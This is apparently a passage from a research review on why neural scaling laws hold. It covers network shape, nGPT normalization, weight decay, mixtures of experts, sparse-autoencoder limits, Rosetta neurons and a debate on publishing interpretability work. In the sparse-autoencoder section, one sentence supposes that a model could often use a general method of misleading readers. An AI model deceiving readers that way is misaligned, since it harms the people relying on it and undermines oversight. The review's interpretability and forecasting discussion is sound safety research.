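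The best depth rose from 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters to 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. A curve fitted to all the shapes gave a best depth proportional to $N^{0.46}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, which implies a width proportional to about $N^{0.27}$. If the best ratio of width to depth were constant, both would grow as $N^{1/3}$.

The ratios themselves differ even more from Liu and Gore's estimates. The best network at 50 million parameters had 40 layers and a width of 332, a width-to-depth ratio of about 8. At 30 million parameters, the best network also had a ratio of about 8, and its validation loss was 1.013 nats per byte, compared with 1.030 for a network with a ratio of 67.

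There are three plausible reasons for the faster growth in depth.

The first is that these models are small and the exponent is imprecise. At 30 million parameters, every shape from 16 to 64 layers came within 0.005 nats of the best, and many configurations had only one training run, so random variation could easily decide which depth is best. The best depths at the smallest and largest sizes imply an exponent of 0.37, which is close to 1/3. Starting instead from the second-smallest size, where a 3-layer network was best, gives 0.59. The fit to all the shapes is more reliable than either estimate, but the optimum is hard to locate by any method because the loss changes so little near it.

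Byte-level text could also be responsible, if interference between tokens causes the width term. With 256 possible tokens, a network with a width of 256 can give each one a perpendicular direction. The lower bound on overlaps then falls faster than 1/m as the width approaches 256, and most of the winning networks had widths between 60 and 332. Sun and colleagues derive a general rule that shows what this would do. If the width term falls with exponent p and the depth term with exponent q, the best depth grows as

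$$N^{\,p/(p+2q)}$$

If p and q are equal, the exponent is 1/3. An exponent of 0.46 requires p to be about 1.7 times q, so a width term that falls unusually fast would move the exponent in the right direction. It would also make extra width less valuable in larger networks, which could explain the low ratios. But in networks with eight layers, the loss kept falling well past a width of 256, from 1.146 at a width of 320 to 0.984 at 732. The wider networks also had five times as much training data, so this doesn't show how much of the drop came from width.

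The training recipe may have favoured deep networks. Sun and colleagues used the same base learning rate for every shape, although the best rate usually changes with width and depth. They also fixed each attention head at only four dimensions, so wider networks had more heads rather than larger ones, up to 500 in the widest. They matched the networks by number of parameters, which did not equalise the compute.

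The evidence doesn't single out one of these explanations. Random variation could account for much of the difference between 0.46 and 1/3, but it is less likely to explain why the best ratios at the five largest sizes were all around 10. Repeating the scan with a normal vocabulary, larger heads and a tuned learning rate for each shape would show whether those choices matter. Sun and colleagues don't offer their result as a rule for large models, and it would be a strange one because the fitted curve would give a model with 70 billion parameters almost 900 layers.

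### What the gradient measure shows

Sun and colleagues wanted to find the best network shapes and explain why they are best. They measured how a trained network's output responds to small changes in each input coordinate. For each pair of coordinates, they calculated how strongly the two responses overlap, averaged over examples. They then computed F, the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. F is large when the output is very sensitive to the input, and when many different changes push the output in the same direction.

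They call this "gradient superposition", but it differs from superposition in the toy model. F describes the whole network's response, including the response's overall strength, so we can't determine from F how many features share the hidden space or how much their directions overlap.

At each size from 10 million parameters up, shapes with a lower loss tended to have a lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. Sun and colleagues explain the positive correlations by supposing that bad shapes amplify errors. They prove that this can happen in linear regression. When a model fits noise in directions that the training data barely constrain, the noise adds the same amount to the average error and to F. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this in language models.

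A low F can also mean that a network has learned very little. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the average training example has an F of zero. In one experiment, a small network trained on 40,000 examples to reconstruct sparse inputs from a two-dimensional summary had a slightly higher loss than that model. F may help describe good network shapes, but so far it hasn't helped researchers find them.

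### nGPT and unit-length vectors

In the superposition theory's toy model, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss at the same width. In their superposition paper, Liu and colleagues therefore propose that encouraging superposition could let smaller language models match larger ones. In the toy model, they weakened superposition with weight decay and strengthened it by nudging vectors towards length 1. They expected weight decay to weaken superposition in language models too, and interpreted an existing architecture, nGPT, as one that encourages it.

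Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, changed the standard transformer in three main ways:

1. After every training step, they rescaled the vectors that make up the weight matrices and embedding tables to length 1. Weight decay then has no purpose, and they removed it.
2. They kept the hidden state at length 1 as well. Each attention or feed-forward block proposes a point on the unit sphere. The state moves a fraction of the way towards that point, initially 5%, and is then back on the sphere after another rescaling. The network learns the fraction separately for each dimension.
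3. They added learned scale factors where unit-length vectors would be too restrictive. For example, the dot product of two such vectors lies between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a softmax over scores in that range could never give a token a probability above 0.015%, so nGPT multiplies each token's score by a learned factor.

The first change resembles Liu and colleagues' method for strengthening superposition, except that it fixes the lengths exactly. Loshchilov and colleagues made it for other reasons, because they wanted dot products to measure similarity accurately and training to be more stable.

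In models with half a billion and a billion parameters, they found that nGPT needed about 4, 10 and 20 times fewer tokens than their standard transformer at context lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each training step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so training was about 6 and 12 times faster at those lengths. They expected better code to reduce the extra time per step.

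### Later tests of the speed-up

Later results are positive but much more modest. 

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) includes an independent check of nGPT. Using their own code, the researchers matched the officially reported losses of both nGPT and the standard transformer at half a billion parameters. They then found that adding only nGPT's rescaling of the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, lowered the standard transformer's final loss by 2.6%. In their own experiments, which used a larger body of text without repeating it, nGPT's speed-up was smaller than the originally reported factors of 4 to 20. They suggest that differences in data, training budget, settings or code could explain the gap.

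The original developers have since reported a smaller figure. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) tested a normalized model with 30 billion parameters that combines attention with another way of processing sequences. It needed about half as many tokens as an unnormalized version to reach the same validation loss. A 21% drop in the data coefficient alone would be enough to produce that saving. But the normalized model also used a modified optimizer and a different learning-rate schedule, and the researchers lacked the compute to test every component separately, so normalization may account for only part of the saving.

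Results from one model size may also fail to carry over to another. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, found that nGPT's best learning rate changes with width and training length. A developer who tunes a small nGPT and reuses its learning rate in a large one could lose some of the benefit. Shigida et al. propose a modified version, νGPT, whose best learning rate stays the same across width, depth and training length.

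### Whether superposition explains the speed-up

A speed-up from normalization doesn't confirm the superposition explanation, because normalization changes several things at once. The effect of rescaling queries and keys suggests that attention contributes to the speed-up. So does the fact that the original speed-up grew with context length, since a longer context doesn't change how many token vectors have to share the output space.

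Normalization can also keep training stable at higher learning rates. *SimpleGPT* (2026) describes an extra normalization step that allows much higher rates and adds about 3% to training time. In Liu and Gore's theory, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a network that can be trained at twice the learning rate would need about half as many steps, even if its features overlapped exactly as before.

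Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary language models they studied were already in strong superposition, and suggest that the softmax may be responsible. So nGPT can't move such a model from weak to strong superposition, at least for tokens. It might still arrange the token vectors better, or help with more abstract features inside the network.

To test whether superposition explains nGPT's benefit, one could train normalized and ordinary networks at several widths, with the learning rate tuned for each, and compare the overlaps between their features at the same loss. This would be a better test than comparing vector lengths, because nGPT sets those to 1 whatever the network has learned. If superposition explains the benefit, smaller overlaps should account for the difference in the width term. If the overlaps are the same, the benefit must have another cause.

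### Weight decay

The argument against weight decay is that it should shrink the vectors of rare features the most, as it did in the toy model. After weight decay shrinks a vector, only the training signal makes it grow again, and rare features get that signal less often.

Language models seem less vulnerable. Developers commonly train them with weight decay, yet Liu and colleagues found no token whose output vector had vanished. Decay strengths in the toy model and in language models aren't directly comparable, because the effect of decay depends on the size of the opposing training signal. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that weight decay in language models mainly keeps training stable. Removing it could therefore do more harm than good unless something else, such as normalization, provides that stability.

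Weight decay is also hard to test in isolation because it changes the speed of learning. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the weight's size. In an example from Loshchilov and colleagues with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.01 can double in 10 steps, while a weight of 1 takes 1,000. Weight decay keeps weights small, so they change faster relative to their size. If a model improves when a researcher lowers its weight decay, the cause could be stronger superposition or this slower relative change.

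A researcher could separate the two by adjusting the learning rate so that vectors turn by the same angle per step with and without weight decay, then comparing the loss on rare and common tokens. If the superposition account is right, removing weight decay should lower the loss most on rare tokens and make their vectors longer. An improvement spread evenly over all tokens would suggest another cause.

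### Wider networks and mixtures of experts

Liu and colleagues also argue that scaling by width is reaching its limits, because widening further is possible but inefficient. They observe that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth, and they expect the loss from processing in the layers to matter more at that scale. At the time, they had no formula for how the loss depends on depth.

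The later formula only partly supports them. For a model with 70 billion parameters at the predicted best shape, the width term is about 0.053 nats and the depth term 0.026. The table shows three ways to make this model four times as large.

| Change | Width and depth terms together | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Double the width only | 0.053 nats | 0.026 nats |
| Quadruple the depth only | 0.060 nats | 0.020 nats |
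| Increase both in proportion | 0.050 nats | 0.029 nats |

Widening a model is inefficient because quadrupling the parameters reduces the loss very little. But adding only layers is worse, so the formula gives no reason to prefer depth to width in a model that already has the best shape.

Mixture-of-experts models add parameters in another way. They replace the single feed-forward block in each layer with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can store more without doing more arithmetic per token. Liu and Gore expect this to leave the exponents unchanged but alter the coefficients, especially the one for depth.

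Michaud has conjectured that the limits of mixture-of-experts models depend on which features occur together. For example, suppose 100 features are divided equally among 10 experts, and each prediction requires five features. If the same expert always holds all five, a router can send the token to that expert alone. If any five features can occur together, they will be spread over about four experts on average. The model then has to use about four times as many experts per token, or make predictions without some of the features it needs.

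Both proposals are untested, but a dataset of artificial skills could test them together. A researcher could generate two versions in which every skill has the same frequency, but skills occur in fixed groups in one and in random combinations in the other. If Michaud is right, a mixture of experts with few active experts should nearly match an ordinary network of the same total size on the grouped version and fall behind on the random one. Repeating the comparison at several network sizes would show whether the gap affects only the coefficient, as Liu and Gore would expect, or also the exponent.

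## Whether explaining scaling advances capabilities or safety

Knowing why scaling laws hold could help developers train stronger models at lower cost and help safety researchers predict and inspect what those models learn. How much a theory helps developers depends on whether it leads to a better coefficient or a better exponent in the scaling law.

### What a better coefficient or exponent would be worth

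The figures below are arithmetic from Liu and Gore's law that reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$, not measurements.

With an exponent of 1/6, a 10% lower coefficient reduces the compute needed to reach a given reducible loss by 47% at any scale, a factor of about 1.9. Suppose instead that a new method raises the exponent from 1/6 to 1/5 and matches the ordinary method's loss at some reference budget. When compute grows K-fold from that budget, the new method's reducible loss falls to $K^{-1/5}$ of its starting value. The ordinary method would need $K^{6/5}$ times the reference budget to reach the same loss, so the higher exponent reduces the compute needed by a factor of $K^{1/5}$.

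| Growth in compute since the reference budget | Worth of a 10% lower coefficient | Worth of an exponent of 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 times the compute | 1.6 times the compute |
| 100 times | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.9 | 15.8 |

The better exponent overtakes the better coefficient once compute has grown about 24-fold, and its advantage keeps growing. But a better exponent would be easy to miss in a small experiment. If a new method with a better exponent started with a reducible loss 10% higher than the old method's, it would catch up only after compute had grown 17-fold, and a developer who compared the two at the reference budget would reject it.

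A lower coefficient can also be hard to detect. By the original Chinchilla law, Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25 nats, so a 10% cut would lower its total loss by only about 1%. That is roughly the additive law's typical error on the same set of runs, but getting the same reduction by scaling would take almost twice the compute.

### A test for an efficiency lever

Liu and colleagues hope their account of superposition will lead to gains like these. Liu and Gore suggest changing activation functions, attention mechanisms, normalization and the mix of training data, because all of them could affect the coefficients. More modestly, they suggest that once a researcher has measured the coefficient for training time, the formula should predict the training curve under any learning-rate schedule, which could save some trial runs.

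The case against explaining scaling as a way to advance capabilities is that laboratories can fit scaling curves and tune their designs without knowing why the curves have that shape. Interpretability researchers did this too in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained a tool for finding features inside one of Anthropic's language models. They varied the tool's size and training time, found that its loss fell approximately as a power of compute, and extrapolated the fits to choose the length and learning rate of their largest run.

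A theory can be credited with an efficiency gain if it predicts a change that developers don't already use, and the change improves a trained model for the predicted reason. The reason matters because a gain that nobody understands may disappear at another scale. No candidate so far meets this standard. Developers were already using nearly the best ratio of width to depth, nGPT came before the superposition account of its speed-up, and putting extra weight on high-loss tokens worked best early in training, when the theory gave the least reason to expect it.

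Interpretability research has produced a more precise example of data selection. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, study "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. They used one that responded to JavaScript to select 16 million tokens from code in several programming languages. After further training on these tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 3.02 on new JavaScript code, compared with 3.59 using a random selection and 3.01 using code selected by its language labels.

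The neuron evidently worked for the expected reason, since it recovered almost all the JavaScript. But it did no better than the labels that came with the data, and JavaScript is easy to recognize. The method would be more useful for a skill nobody can label, which the experiment did not test.

Interpretability has influenced model design before. The case best known in safety circles is H3, a language-model architecture that drew on interpretability research. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, knew of other researchers who had credited interpretability for an advance, but of none whose advance had reached state-of-the-art models. The commenter attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that structure people build into networks usually loses its advantage as compute grows. The post also lists exceptions, such as residual connections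 and layer normalization. Because so few advances last, a short record without a lasting one is weak evidence that interpretability won't produce one, and the commenter acknowledged that a single lasting advance could matter a great deal.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page hosted at Stanford, gives a more favourable account. It credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements, including work on attention sinks, which are positions in the text that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. It concedes that these analyses were often informal and relied partly on intuition. If we count them as interpretability, then interpretability has already improved models. However, they aren't evidence that a theory of scaling exponents can improve models, because none of them started from such a theory.

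### Forecasting abilities from their frequencies

One safety benefit would be advance warning of dangerous abilities. In the quantization model, if data are the limit, a skill ten times as rare as a known one should appear after training on ten times as much data. If parameters are the limit, it should appear in a model $10^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ times as large, or 5.5 times for α = 0.35. A safety team that knew how often a dangerous ability helps to predict text could prepare tests before the training run in which the ability should appear.

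Such forecasts are a long way off. Nobody knows how to measure how often an ability such as planning a cyberattack is used, and a word count would be a poor substitute. Skills also differ in difficulty, and in small models the same ability appeared at very different times across random seeds. A forecast would have to give a range of scales, which could be wide.

A forecast of the loss alone would not be enough. Liu and colleagues point out that two models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning, or in how much they gain from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The frequencies of skills in the training text don't directly show what a model learns during reinforcement learning.

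### What sparse autoencoders would miss

The long tail of rare features is also a problem for interpretability tools. The tool that Templeton and colleagues trained is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It converts the hidden state x into feature strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state by adding up one direction $W_i$ for each active feature:

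$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i W_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|W_i\|$$

Here b is a learned constant. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead" (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left about 12 million live ones.

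Templeton and colleagues then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one in 12 million tokens. They infer that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

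Training such a dictionary would take far more data and compute. They expect training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute in proportion to features times training steps. If the share of dead features stayed the same, going from 12 million to a billion live features would take about 83 times as much data and 7,000 times as much compute.

These results are better evidence about the autoencoder than about the language model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest dictionary. The autoencoder was trained on text similar to the model's training data, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the link with frequency came from the autoencoder's training or the model's. A concept without its own feature may also still be present in the reconstruction. The researchers note that a feature for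 large non-capital cities and another for New York state would together identify New York City.

Michaud concludes from this that if scaling mainly adds ever rarer mechanisms, sparse autoencoders must grow along with the models they are meant to explain. If each quantum corresponds to one feature, the quantization model implies that a model ten times as large would need ten times as many live features. If instead a concept of frequency p continues to require about 1/p live features, the larger model would need 22 times as many for α = 0.35.

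If larger models instead learn mechanisms that are common but hard to learn, those mechanisms would still be findable. A dictionary with a few thousand live features should be able to capture a mechanism used on one token in a thousand, however long the model took to learn it. The difference between rare and hard-to-learn mechanisms matters for safety because a model probably uses knowledge of an obscure toxin rarely, but could often use a general method of misleading readers.

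Evidence from Rosetta neurons suggests that larger models learn rarer mechanisms. Dravid and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated these neurons in Pythia models of different sizes. In larger models, more of those texts were code and mathematics and fewer were general prose, although every model had trained on the same data. But code and mathematics may also be harder to learn than prose, so the shift could instead mean that larger models learn harder mechanisms.

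### Features compared with quanta

The features in a dictionary can split when the dictionary grows, whereas quanta are indivisible, so a list of features is not a list of quanta. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The number of features therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of dictionary size. The number of gradient clusters in Michaud and colleagues' search for quanta also depended partly on a choice by the researchers. However, some features in the larger dictionaries were new, such as a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest one.

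Features and quanta also reduce different kinds of error. Learning a quantum lowers the loss on text, while adding a feature lowers the autoencoder's reconstruction error, even if the model makes little use of that feature. Some features do resemble skills. One was active on code functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to be active on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3.

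Some properties don't correspond to a single direction. Interpretability researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. An autoencoder can only approximate a curve with a set of directions, and it can always reduce the error a little by adding another direction.

By a rough calculation, one curve could take up dozens of features in a dictionary. Suppose a property that is active on 1% of tokens varies evenly around a circle, and the autoencoder uses one feature at a time to represent it. With k evenly spaced directions, the remaining error is about $\pi^2/(3k^2)$ of the signal. Until the circle has about 90 directions, adding another reduces the total error more than adding a feature for a concept found once in 12 million tokens. If a model contains many common curves like this, a larger dictionary might describe them in finer detail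 before it added features for the rare mechanisms. Enlarging the autoencoder along with the model, as Michaud's argument requires, might then not be enough to capture those mechanisms.

Inspecting individual neurons has a similar limit. Dravid and colleagues compared families of language models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. If the total grew 50-fold, the Rosetta neurons' share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. Untrained networks had few Rosetta neurons and no such trend. Rosetta neurons became more selective in larger models, while the other neurons remained unselective.

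To explain this, they suppose that a network divides a limited budget for isolating features in single neurons. The feature with rank k has an importance proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and isolating it with clarity $s_k$ brings a benefit of $\ln(1+s_k)$ times its importance. If the total clarity cannot exceed an amount proportional to the number of neurons M, the best division is

$$s_k = \left(\frac{k_0}{k}\right)^{\alpha+1} - 1 \quad \text{for } k < k_0, \qquad k_0 \propto M^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

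and every feature beyond rank $k_0$ stays mixed with others. Most of the extra budget makes the already clear features clearer, so the number of isolated features grows more slowly than M. The measured exponents imply an α between about 0.4 and 1. The model assumes a power law of importance, as the quantization model does, and Dravid and colleagues have not derived it from how networks train.

The Rosetta neurons are also relevant to an argument about what interpretability can find. *Scaling Laws and Superposition* (2024) argues that, given the scaling laws, two common assumptions cannot both hold: that sparse features in superposition fully describe what a network represents, and that separately trained models have the same features. The shrinking share of matching neurons isn't strong evidence against shared features, because two models could represent the same feature but spread it over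 their neurons differently, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it.

### Whether to publish

Concern over H3 helped start a debate among safety researchers about whether publishing interpretability work speeds up capabilities. In the comments on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, the main argument for publishing was that few people work on interpretability and many work on capabilities, so open publication should help interpretability more in relative terms. Another commenter argued that interpretability tools become good because many people use and fix them, as happened with software libraries. The commenter preferred a future in which capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can look inside their models.

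The main objection was that understanding a network and improving it can't be separated. One commenter thought current work was safe to publish only because it explained so little. If a tool could explain a game-playing network well enough for someone to rewrite it by hand as an ordinary program, it would advance capabilities and alignment by roughly similar amounts. Another saw a cycle in which researchers come to understand a network, someone uses that understanding to build a more complicated one, and understanding falls behind again. This commenter preferred to share results within a small group.

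The participants also disagreed about whether interpretability research has helped engineers so far. One pointed out that machine-learning courses often assign articles by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and took this as a sign that the articles help engineers. Another replied that courses assign them because they are interesting and well presented. The two discussed odds for a bet on whether good engineers would put any of the articles among their ten most useful readings, but they had no survey to settle it. Commenters also disagreed, mostly on the basis of guesses, about whether Anthropic's interpretability team is under pressure to help with capabilities.

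Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, citing both safety and competition. They still published the method and the results on frequency, so a laboratory can withhold the facts most useful to competitors without keeping the whole study secret.

Whether the work advances capabilities or safety is harder to judge for theories of scaling than for most interpretability research. One commenter argued that research which isn't trying to get more out of training is unlikely to do so by accident, since many people already try and find it hard. This argument offers little reassurance about theories whose developers hope to make training cheaper, though the same difficulty is a reason to expect many of their proposals to fail.

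The decision could also differ from one result to another. The link between a concept's frequency and the size of dictionary needed to find it helps people plan inspections but seems unlikely to speed up training. A method for predicting a new architecture's coefficients would mostly help developers. A reliable forecast of when an ability will appear would help both safety teams, who could prepare their tests, and developers, who could decide which training run to pay for.
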